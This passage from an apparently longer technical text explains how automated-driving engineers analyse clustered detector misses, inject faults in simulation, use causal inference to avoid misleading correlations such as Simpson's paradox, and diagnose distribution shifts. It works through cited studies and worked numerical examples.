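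The engineers then add the car's components to the model and work backwards from the brakes towards the camera. For each component, they look for the *weakest precondition* of the dangerous output, which is the complete set of inputs that produce it. It is called "weakest" because it leaves out no input that could produce that output. In the case study, the planning software fails to brake in exactly those steps in which the tracker reports no vehicle, so the pattern for the tracker's output is also at least 19 steps in 150.

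The tracker is harder to reverse because it bridges short gaps, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a set of miss sequences that is larger than the exact one but easier to state. The tracker can hide misses but never adds any, so a crash requires at least 19 misses by the detector. The set of all sequences with at least 19 misses therefore contains every dangerous sequence, and the resulting requirement on the detector is never too lax. It is stricter than necessary because the set also contains many harmless sequences, such as 19 isolated misses that the tracker would bridge.

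The backward reasoning stops at the detector because nobody can list every series of images that would make a neural network miss a vehicle 19 times. Instead, testers run the detector on recordings and estimate how often this pattern of misses occurs for different vehicles, roads and weather.

The results go into a fault tree whose nodes are patterns over time instead of single events. In the simplest version, a pattern of detector misses causes a pattern of tracker misses, which causes an interruption in braking. If the car can also underestimate its own speed, the tree has a second branch. Misses and speed errors are independent in this system and both are rare, so the probability of hazardous braking is approximately the sum of their probabilities. Redundant sensors need a different calculation because the danger is that they fail together.

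To test the analysis, Czarnecki and Kuwajima used WISE-ADS, a working automated driving system, in a detailed simulator. They recalibrated the model to match this car, which normally stops within 56 frames. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, because the car could make up for seven by braking harder and the tracker would bridge another nine. They then ran 100 trials for each number of misses, suppressing the detector's output for that many frames at the worst moment they could find using the model. With 23 misses the car never crashed, with 24 it crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it always crashed.

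The model's threshold was therefore conservative by seven frames, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible while the obstacle was undetected. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose basing the requirement on the observed threshold instead, so that developers limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames. This requirement is less conservative. 23 misses are not certain to be safe, because a hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

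The method's 500 simulations took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, while a search through random error sequences would probably have needed orders of magnitude more. But the method depends on components whose outputs people can interpret. In a driving system trained as one large network, the parts exchange numbers with no plain meaning, so engineers cannot tell which of them correspond to a missed vehicle.

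Czarnecki and Kuwajima also dispute that engineers need to identify triggering conditions, which the 2022 standard asks them to do. A detector may miss a car because of its surroundings or because of image noise that nobody can describe. They argue that engineers can divide the operating conditions into classes, measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each, and compare the total with the acceptance criterion. This comparison is enough to decide whether a given car is safe enough under the tested conditions. It is less helpful for deciding what to change, and they accept that knowing the trigger can help engineers correct the underlying insufficiency.

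### Ten misses in a row

Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and that ten misses in a row cause a crash. If misses were independent between frames, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. At ten frames a second, with a pedestrian always in view, such a run would begin about once in 34,000 years.

In practice, a detector's misses cluster in time. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, so successive results are correlated. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall is still hard to see a tenth of a second later. The paper models this with a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each object is either detectable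 or not, and it tends to stay in the same state.

Let m be the share of frames in which the detector misses the pedestrian and q the chance that one miss is followed by another. Then

P(ten misses from a given frame) = m · q⁹

With m = 5% and q = 90%, this is about 1.9%, and a run of ten or more misses begins every 52 seconds on average. The detector's average accuracy is still 95% because it misses only about 0.5% of the frames that follow a correct detection.

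| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Chance of ten misses from a given frame |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 0.7% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1.9% |

All four detectors would get the same score on a test that counts correct frames. Such a test can also lead developers to choose the wrong improvement. Halving the last detector's misses, from 5% to 2.5% of frames, would halve the chance of ten misses in a row to about 1%. Reducing q from 90% to 80% would lower that chance to 0.7% without improving average accuracy.

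Requirements on short sequences are more informative. In SMIRK, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may contain more than one missed detection of a pedestrian. The figure would be 2.3% for the independent detector in this example and 5.9% for the most persistent one, so both would fail, but the test would show the difference between them.

*The missing link* calls such a formula a linking expression because it links errors in single frames to a dangerous pattern. The paper also warns that the expression can change with the conditions. Rain might barely change the average miss rate but make misses last longer, so an engineer who measured q in dry weather could not rely on that value in rain.

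Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how clustering missed detections in time affects Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They replaced its perception with a program that knew the true positions of all objects but left some out for a time, following a two-state Markov chain. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. More frequent detection reduced collisions until the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, but made no difference beyond that. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more, and even with poor detection the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

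In another of their scenarios, the danger came from short, frequent interruptions in tracking. A pedestrian crossed the road, and the program reported the pedestrian in every frame but often as a new object. Apollo needs a series of positions for the same object to estimate its speed. As the chance of losing the track approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer predict where the pedestrian was going and did not brake. Developers therefore need to know how the planning software uses the detector's output, because minimising the longest gap is not enough.

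Piazzoni and colleagues also tested the car with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road. It failed even when its perception was perfect because the fault lay in the planning software, so improving the detector could not have prevented the failure.

### The same error in different driving states

A run of misses that would be fatal on a fast road may not matter in a traffic jam. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) estimate how much the driving state changes the risk. Their model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard ahead requires it to brake. The car moves between states at random, at rates the researchers took from recordings of human drivers.

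An accident can happen only in the four braking states. When the car enters one, it may detect the hazard immediately, detect it late or miss it. In one set of experiments, the researchers made the car miss one hazard in a thousand in one braking state and made its perception perfect in the other three. They did this for each state in turn and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of uninterrupted driving.

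The same failure rate did the most damage in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving at intersections, slow driving at intersections, and slow driving between them. Popov and colleagues advise developers to improve perception in that order. When the car could overlook hazards in all four states, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%, and that of a minor one about 0.12%.

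Part of this ranking comes from the model's definitions. Accidents above 15 m/s count as serious and all others as minor, so a perception failure at low speed could not have caused a serious accident. The difference between intersections and open road is a real result, but it probably reflects how often drivers brake in each place as well as how dangerous a missed detection is. The drivers in the recordings went from fast, unhindered driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice inside one. In a city with different roads, the ranking could change even if the detector and the car stayed the same.

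Popov and colleagues also found that the delay before the car notices an overlooked hazard had little effect. This seems to contradict Piazzoni and colleagues' finding about long gaps, but Popov and colleagues' experiments made an accident during the delay impossible or very unlikely, so the model was unlikely to show an effect. Their results are more useful for comparing driving states than for deciding how long a detector may safely miss a hazard.

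### Injecting errors on purpose

Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor guide to the effects of a missed detection, because misses tend to occur in darkness, rain and other conditions that are dangerous anyway. Engineers can separate these effects by causing the miss themselves in a simulator, an intervention written do(E = miss). Any difference in braking then comes from the miss and not from the weather.

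Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this notation explicitly. They defined a car's safety margin δ as the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault f is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it:

δ > 0 and δ_do(f) ≤ 0

In one example, another driver's lane change had already reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2, so a single corrupted throttle command, 0.6 instead of 0.2, was enough to cause a crash.

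The moments when a wrong output leads to a hazard are rare, and random testing seldom finds them. Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults into driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks, and none led to a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. The systems recalculated their commands many times a second, smoothed out sudden changes, and usually had room to recover. Corrupting the throttle command in 20 to 30 consecutive frames did produce hazards.

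The researchers built a causal graph of the driving system to find the dangerous single faults, with arrows from perception to planning to the controls and from each moment to the next. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults, then used it to predict δ after every possible fault. This identified 561 critical faults in three driving scenarios in less than four hours. When the researchers injected these faults into Baidu's system, 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. The 460 faults came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes, typically those in which the car first detected a pedestrian or began to brake.

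The published speed-up of 3,690-fold compares four hours with the 615 days that testing every fault by simulation would have taken. But the 615 days cover one scenario, while the 561 faults came from three, and the four hours leave out the 54 hours the researchers needed to simulate the faults they had found. With both corrections, the speed-up is about 760-fold. The result also qualifies the rule that one wrong output is rarely dangerous. A single error can be dangerous when the car has almost no safety margin left, and engineers can search for those moments.

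Later researchers injected errors between perception and planning, so they did not need to know which sensor or network an error came from. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. They injected errors in 9,661 of these and compared the results with the rest. Failing to detect vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and detecting vehicles that did not exist multiplied them by 2.2. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

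The effect also depended on which vehicle the error involved. Missing the first vehicle in the line, or falsely detecting one in its place, multiplied the odds of a collision by about six. The same errors with the third vehicle cut the odds by roughly three-quarters. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the particular speeds and positions in their scenario, and it would be unwise to conclude that some misses make cars safer. An average over all missed vehicles would have hidden this difference.

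Their comparison of intermittent and permanent errors supports the calculation about ten misses in a row. For intermittent errors, the simulator chose at random in every cycle whether to inject one. For permanent errors, it chose once, with the same probability, and kept any error until the end of the run. Both methods corrupt about the same share of cycles on average, but the second concentrates the corrupted cycles in a few runs. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and permanent ones by 3.9.

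The study's other measure, the closest distance to another vehicle, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.62 metres in the runs without injection and 1.73 metres less in the runs assigned permanent errors. But given the probabilities used, only about 18% of the runs assigned errors contained one. If the rest behaved like the runs without injection, the average distance in the runs with an error would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62. Something else must have differed between the two groups. Injection isolates the effect of an error only if the runs being compared differ in no other way.

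More recent projects automate the choice of errors and use real hardware. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), language models generate test cases. A program injects these faults into a running vehicle simulation and compares the results with a fault-free run. The simulated vehicle coped with a delayed pedal signal during the first 120 seconds, but the same fault caused unacceptable changes in engine speed later in the drive. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests on physical computing hardware with delayed sensor data, misaligned sensors and flipped bits in the processors. If a delay is longer than the perception model can tolerate, the test treats the frame as lost.

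Engineers can learn what an error does by injecting it, but not how often it occurs. To estimate its frequency, they need the detector's record on real images, including how its misses cluster. They can then multiply the probability of each dangerous pattern of misses by the probability that it causes a crash, provided both figures apply to the same conditions. For example, if a detector produces long runs of misses mainly in heavy rain, engineers have to inject those runs on a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop.

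## Correlation and intervention in test results

Engineers can inject errors to learn how a missed detection affects the car. To prevent misses, they also need to know what causes them, and they usually look for the causes in test results. They sort the detector's results by weather, light or clothing, find the conditions in which it does best, and try to make those conditions more common. This can make the detector worse, because a condition can accompany good results without causing them.

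### Weather, luminance and missed objects

Gansch and colleagues illustrate the problem with the weather (W), the intensity of light coming from an object (its luminance, L), and whether a camera-based detector misses the object (E). Weather affects luminance, and both affect misses, so the arrows are W → L, W → E and L → E. Weather therefore confounds the relationship between luminance and misses. The numbers are invented rather than measured on a real system, so the example shows how the mistake can arise but not how common it is.

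The first table gives the weather and the luminance of objects in it.

| Weather | Share of all objects | Low luminance | Medium luminance | High luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Rain | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Snow | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The second gives the share of objects that the detector misses.

| Weather | Low luminance | Medium luminance | High luminance |
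|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Rain | 7.5% | 7% | 8% |
| Snow | 11% | 9% | 10.5% |

In sunshine the detector misses 0.05 × 4% + 0.40 × 3.5% + 0.55 × 4% = 3.8% of objects. The same calculation gives 7.3% in rain and 10.35% in snow. Weighted by how common each kind of weather is, the overall miss rate is

P(E) = 0.6 × 3.8% + 0.3 × 7.3% + 0.1 × 10.35% ≈ 5.5%

Suppose testers have results for 100,000 objects and pick out the 40,000 with high luminance. Of these, 33,000 are in sunshine, 6,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. The detector misses 1,320 in sunshine, 480 in rain and 105 in snow, or 1,905 in all, which is about 4.8%. The miss rate is 5.3% for medium luminance and 8.2% for low luminance, so brighter objects seem easier to detect.

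Yet in every row of the second table, the detector misses more objects at high luminance than at medium luminance. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes as an association in the whole data that is reversed in each subgroup. The detector misses fewer high-luminance objects overall because 82.5% of them are in sunshine, compared with 53% of medium-luminance objects, and it works best in sunshine at any luminance.

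### The adjustment formula

To find out what high luminance itself does, an engineer has to imagine setting it to high for every object while leaving the weather alone. This intervention, do(L = high), cuts the arrow from weather to luminance. Sunny, rainy and snowy objects then keep their original shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the miss rate follows from the adjustment formula:

P(E | do(L = high)) = Σ_w P(E | L = high, W = w) · P(W = w)
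= 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

The observed rate of 4.8% averages the same three miss rates, but weights them by how often each weather condition occurs among high-luminance objects, P(W = w | L = high), which is 82.5%, 15% and 2.5%.

| Luminance | Miss rate when testers observe it | Miss rate when engineers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

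High luminance ranks best by correlation but worst under intervention. Low luminance looked much more harmful than it is because four-fifths of the dim objects were in rain or snow.

### Two brightness corrections

An engineer could use either column to design software that adjusts the brightness of each camera image before it reaches the detector. Gansch and colleagues compare two such corrections, one based on the correlation and the other on the causal effect.

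| Original luminance | Correction based on the correlation | Correction based on the causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% become medium | 10% become medium |
| Medium | 50% become high | No change |
| High | No change | 40% become medium |
| **Overall miss rate** | **5.66%** | **5.39%** |

The 50% for medium luminance is an inference from the published miss rate, which it reproduces.

Without correction, the detector missed 5,505 of 100,000 objects. The first correction brightens 22,500 medium-luminance images, which causes about 173 more misses. It also raises some dim images to medium, which prevents about 17, so the detector misses 156 more objects overall. The second correction instead darkens 16,000 bright images and prevents about 113 misses in total.

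The engineer would also have made a false forecast from the correlation. Applying the observed miss rates to the new mix of brightness levels predicts an overall miss rate of 5.35% for the first correction and 5.54% for the second. This makes the first correction, which is harmful, look like an improvement, and the useful second one look slightly worse than doing nothing.

The example assumes that a brightened image of a dim object is as easy for the detector as an image of a well-lit one. But brightening also amplifies noise, and it can't restore detail that the camera never captured. "Set the luminance to high" therefore doesn't fully describe an intervention until engineers specify whether they mean street lamps, headlights or software. The possible gain is also small. Even a perfect correction to medium brightness would leave a miss rate of 5.1%, because the weather causes most of the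 variation directly, so developers might do better to work on rain and snow.

### When recorded data are enough

A causal effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together determine its value. The effect of luminance is identifiable here because the testers recorded the weather. More generally, *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) notes that when every variable in the graph is observed, the effect of any intervention can be determined from observational data. This holds only if the graph is correct.

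Some effects remain identifiable when variables are missing, a point already made in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013). The usual test is the back-door criterion, set out in *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (2012). A set of recorded variables Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect, and
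2. Z blocks all paths from X to Y that begin with an arrow into X.

In the example, the only such path is L ← W → E, and adjusting for weather blocks it. The first condition keeps engineers from adjusting for too much. If luminance affects misses partly by changing image contrast, comparing only images with equal contrast hides part of the effect they want to measure.

The data must also contain enough cases of each combination, a requirement called positivity. Only 1% of the objects are both in snow and highly luminous, so a test with 500 objects would include about five of them, too few to estimate a miss rate of 10.5%. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a check of how the driving simulator CARLA scores violations. Two of the four driving programs never hit a pedestrian, so their recordings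 could not show whether the simulator applied the right penalty for hitting one.

The same reasoning applies when testers compare groups of people. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that a medical model can predict as well as the data allow for every group of patients and still score differently between groups, because the groups differ in other characteristics. They suggest reweighting the test results so that the groups match more closely on those characteristics, which is similar to how the adjustment formula handles the weather. For example, if a detector misses road workers more often than other pedestrians, engineers should first check whether the test images show the workers mostly at night.

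Reweighting is harder to justify when data collection depends on the results. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected. A carmaker that stores only recordings in which the driver had to take over has this problem, because those recordings leave out most of the cases where the detector worked.

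### An unmeasured common cause

Suppose the testers had not recorded the weather. They would know how often each luminance occurs and how often the detector misses objects at each one. Two models fit these figures exactly. In one, the weather has no effect, and setting the luminance to high gives a miss rate of 4.8%. In the other, the weather has the effects shown in the tables above, and the same intervention gives 5.85%. More recordings of the same kind would make the observed rates more precise but would never show which model is correct.

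Without assumptions about the missing cause, the data are consistent with a wide range of miss rates under do(L = high). Of all objects, 1.9% had high luminance and were missed. Another 60% had lower luminance, and the recordings don't show whether the detector would have missed them at high luminance. The miss rate would be 1.9% if it had found them all and 61.9% if it had missed them all.

Engineers can sometimes narrow this range to a single value by using other variables, such as a proxy for the missing cause. The speed of the windscreen wipers is one such proxy, but adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding because wipers measure the weather imperfectly. According to *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026), however, suitable proxies let engineers rewrite the adjustment formula using only recorded variables.

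Another option is the front-door criterion, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends. The criterion requires a recorded intermediate variable that carries the whole effect and that the hidden cause does not influence directly. Such a variable is hard to find when the hidden cause is the weather, which can affect the light, the air, the lens and the road surface.

Foster and colleagues tried a third option, an instrument. This is a variable that affects the supposed cause, influences the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. They wanted to know whether a newer version of CARLA needed more computing time for each second of simulated driving. Traffic affects both the simulated time a drive takes and the computing time, but the simulator does not log the number of vehicles and pedestrians by default. They therefore used route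 length as the instrument. They divided its effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time, which correctly gives the computing time added by each simulated second if the relationships are linear.

For one driving program, this method estimated that each simulated second took 4.5 seconds of computing in the old version and 6.8 in the new one. The researchers then obtained the missing traffic counts and adjusted for traffic directly, which gave 4.5 and 6.7. Ignoring traffic gave the same two figures. Across all the programs, the unadjusted estimates had a median error of 0.001, compared with 0.31 for the instrument. The instrument also led to a different verdict for one of the four programs. The confounding in the graph was real but tiny, which the researchers could establish only after they had the counts.

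For complicated graphs, engineers can use do-calculus, three rules for turning an expression containing do(...) into one with only observable probabilities. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains that the rules are complete for the standard problem, so if they cannot remove the do(...), no other method can compute the effect from that graph and those data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* proves that the rules are not complete for a broader class of problems.

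Engineers may not be able to list the confounders in systems that learn to drive directly from camera images. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes the hidden common cause in such a system as having too many dimensions for the adjustment formula, and trains the network to represent it with a learned proxy. The results then depend on whether the proxy captures the real common cause, and good driving on similar recordings is weak evidence that it does.

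### Controlled tests of light and clothing

A controlled test avoids these difficulties because the tester sets the variable, as in error injection. The weather then no longer affects the road's brightness, whether or not anyone records the weather.

Darkness is a good candidate for such a test. Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but shows no benefit on unlit roads at night, according to earlier research cited by Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. Lamps seem an obvious remedy, but unlit roads differ from lit ones in other ways, such as how fast people drive on them. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, Kidd and Spivey drove three cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing a dark test road. They varied the street lighting and the mannequin's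 clothing independently. The results for two of the cars, as average reductions in speed with low beams, appear in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025):

| Car and clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
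| Mazda CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5, reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Either car, reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. The effect of light therefore depends on the car and the pedestrian. Light helped the Honda and the Mazda when the mannequin wore black, but neither car responded at all to the strips, which are meant to help human drivers recognise people. The source of the light also mattered. With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, switching the Mazda to high beams raised its speed reduction from 30% to 68%, while 10 lux of street lighting with low beams made almost no difference.

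Each average comes from at most six runs, so the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% under brighter lighting could be due to chance. The test also measured braking, not detection, so it cannot show whether the cameras failed to detect the figure with the strips or later software rejected it.

For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, tested four other cars with a mannequin in certified high-visibility clothing. By day the cars avoided the mannequin 95% of the time. At night the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

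Testing thousands of combinations of conditions on a track is too expensive, and testers can't schedule fog. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, therefore edited the weather in 7,481 street photographs. Each edited photograph keeps the original's vehicles in the same places, while fog, rain and darkness vary independently. At the strongest fog setting, only about 5% of the light from a vehicle 50 metres away reaches the camera.

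The researchers compared three detectors by their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. In clear conditions, YOLO11s scored 0.78 and RT-DETR-L scored 0.70. With medium fog and the strongest darkness, YOLO11s fell to 0.64, below the required 0.65, while RT-DETR-L scored 0.67. This result was unusual, since YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007 of the 4,201 conditions and RT-DETR-L in 489. But engineers who had only the clear-weather scores would have chosen the wrong detector for those conditions. Li and colleagues also reduced the number of tests needed to map a detector's limits from 729 to about 69 by choosing each new combination according to how much uncertainty it would resolve.

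Edited photographs include only the effects that someone has programmed. They leave out drops on the lens, for example. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether their results hold in natural weather on new routes.

Even a well-controlled change can affect test results for an unexpected reason. Foster and colleagues switched the simulated car from a Lincoln to a much smaller BMW, and two driving programs trained in the Lincoln committed more serious violations. A third program, which received the true positions of all road users and had not been trained on any car, did slightly better in the BMW. The change of car improved this program's results without improving its driving, because some scenarios started with the car already committing a violation, for instance just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the shorter BMW.

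### Whether safety engineers need interventional claims

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that safety assurance takes more than prediction, because predicting what is likely differs from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Safety engineers have to choose between measures, such as brightening images or lighting roads, and justify their choice.
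2. Every such measure sets a variable in a new way or replaces a mechanism.
3. The right choice depends on how often errors and harm will occur once the measure is in place.
4. Recorded error rates give that figure only if no common cause affects both the variable and the errors, or if engineers adjust for every such cause.
5. Common causes, such as weather and traffic, are widespread on public roads.

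It follows that engineers need claims about interventions and cannot simply read them off recorded results.

Prediction is enough when nothing will be changed. If a regulator only has to decide whether a finished detector misses fewer than 7% of objects, and the car will meet the same mix of weather as in the tests, the overall rate of 5.5% is all the regulator needs. Likewise, when a car on the road measures high luminance, its expected miss rate is 4.8%. The interventional figure of 5.85% would be wrong here, because the car has not changed the luminance, and high luminance is a sign of sunshine. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's proposal to measure how often dangerous patterns of misses occur, without looking for their triggers, also relies on prediction.

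The reply even applies to one of Zou's own examples. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but Zou argues that engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates. If it deteriorates because of fog, as it did in the past, the learned association still predicts collisions correctly. The association fails when the cause is new, such as a scratched lens, because other drivers slow down in fog but not when one car's camera is scratched.

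The first premise therefore does not describe all of safety engineering, but the reply applies to only a narrow set of decisions. Removing the safety driver after a test programme is a change, and so is sending the car to a new city, where even the frequency of rain may differ. If the predicted miss rate is too high, the engineers must then decide what to change, so the first premise applies again.

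A different objection is that engineers don't need a causal model to find out whether a measure works, because they can try it and count the errors without drawing a graph or adjusting for anything. This is compatible with the conclusion, since a trial is an intervention. The objection is convincing for the brightness corrections, because the developers can run the same stored images through the detector with and without each correction and would soon see which one helps.

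Trials are less practical when engineers cannot replay the same scenes. To compare the uncorrected detector with the first correction on separate drives, they would need about 340,000 independent objects for each. That sample would give them an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5.5% to 5.66% at the usual 5% significance level. Street lamps are even harder to test this way, because a city has to install them first. In such cases, a causal graph helps engineers decide which measures are worth a trial. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes using causal models even earlier, to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, and illustrates the method with examples from automated driving.

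## Distribution shift as a change in part of the graph

The forecasts in the last section assumed that 60% of objects would appear in sun, 30% in rain and 10% in snow, and that the detector's miss rate in each condition would stay the same. Once a car is on the road, a hard winter can increase the share of objects that appear in snow, or grit can scratch the camera lens and change the miss rates. Both are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. They need different fixes, and a causal graph helps engineers tell them apart.

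The causal graph of weather (W), luminance (L) and misses (E) has one factor for each mechanism:

P(W, L, E) = P(W) · P(L | W) · P(E | W, L)

A distribution shift is a change in one or more of these factors. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the distribution of a variable with no causes in the graph a marginal mechanism, and the dependence of a variable on its direct causes a causal mechanism. More frequent snow changes the marginal mechanism P(W). A scratched lens changes the causal mechanism P(E | W, L), because the detector misses more objects in the same weather and light.

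When one factor changes, engineers usually expect the others to stay the same. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the principle behind this expectation, that the mechanisms of a system do not inform or influence each other. If the principle is right, engineers who find the changed factor can remeasure it and keep their estimates of the rest.

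### More snow or a worn lens

Suppose the car moves to a region with 30% sun, 30% rain and 40% snow. If the detector keeps its miss rate for each kind of weather, the overall rate becomes

0.3 × 3.8% + 0.3 × 7.3% + 0.4 × 10.35% ≈ 7.5%

It was 5.5% before the move. The detector has not changed, and it works as well as before in each kind of weather. The calculation assumes that each kind of weather still brings the same mix of bright and dim objects, because the three rates are averages over luminance.

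Now suppose the car stays where it was, but wear on the lens raises the miss rate in all weather by 36%, an invented figure. The overall miss rate is again 7.5%.

| | Sun | Rain | Snow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weather, clean lens | 3.8% | 7.3% | 10.35% | 5.5% |
| Snowier weather, clean lens | 3.8% | 7.3% | 10.35% | 7.5% |
| Old weather, worn lens | 5.2% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| Snowier weather, worn lens | 5.2% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

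An engineer who tracks only the overall miss rate cannot tell the second and third rows apart. Sorting the misses by weather shows the difference. A new lens would bring the car in the third row back to 5.5%, but it would not help the car in the second row, which needs a detector that works better in snow or a rule against driving in snow.

A change in how often an unrecorded cause occurs can look exactly like a change in a causal mechanism. Suppose the engineer has records of luminance but not of weather, and sorts the objects by luminance. When the car with the clean lens moves to the snowier region, only P(W) changes, but the miss rate rises from 8.2% to 10.0% for objects of low luminance, from 5.3% to 6.6% for medium and from 4.8% to 5.9% for high. More of the objects at each luminance level are now in snow, so the detector seems to have become worse at every level, as it would with a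 worn lens.

Wear can also change the structure of the graph, not just the numbers in its tables. Ullrich and colleagues observe that moderate wear in a machine leaves the causal relationships intact, while serious damage such as deformation can make the old model wrong. A slightly scratched lens raises the miss rates, but a cracked one might scatter light from a low sun across the image, and the engineers would then have to add the sun's position to the graph.

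### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers usually classify shifts without drawing a graph. They write X for the input, such as an image, and Y for the correct answer, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define the three common terms as follows:

| Term | What changes | What stays the same |
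|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X) | The correct answers for a given input, P(Y \| X) |
| Label shift | The mix of correct answers, P(Y) | The inputs that go with a given answer, P(X \| Y) |
| Concept shift | The correct answers for a given input, P(Y \| X) | The mix of inputs, P(X) |

The move to a snowier region is a covariate shift as long as the probability of each label given an image stays the same. None of these types of shift is defined by the component's errors, so any of them may raise the miss rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

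Whether a term corresponds to a single changed mechanism depends on the direction of the arrow between X and Y. If the input causes the answer, P(Y | X) is a mechanism and can stay fixed while the inputs change. Ullrich and colleagues point out that in object recognition, the object causes the image, so the component must infer the cause from its effect. The stable mechanism here is P(X | Y). If the share of positive cases changes, P(Y | X) changes too, even though no causal mechanism has changed.

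For example, suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of patients with a certain disease and 10% of patients without it. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of those with a shadow are ill. In a screening programme where only 2% have the disease, 16% of those with a shadow are ill. The disease produces shadows at the same rate in both settings, but a model that learned in the clinic to treat a shadow as probable disease will be wrong about most of the people with shadows in the screening programme.

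The definitions are also easy to misapply. Hodge and colleagues list system faults, including blurred cameras and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, among the causes of covariate shift. But their definition of covariate shift requires the correct answer for a given input to stay the same, and these faults can change it. If a component trained on Celsius begins to receive Fahrenheit, a reading of 30 that used to mean a hot day now means frost. With a blurred camera, a grey smear that used to be a distant post may now be a nearby pedestrian. Drawing the graph avoids the mistake because it puts the temperature and the reading, or the scene and the image, in separate nodes with a mechanism between them that can fail.

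### Scanners, patients and labels

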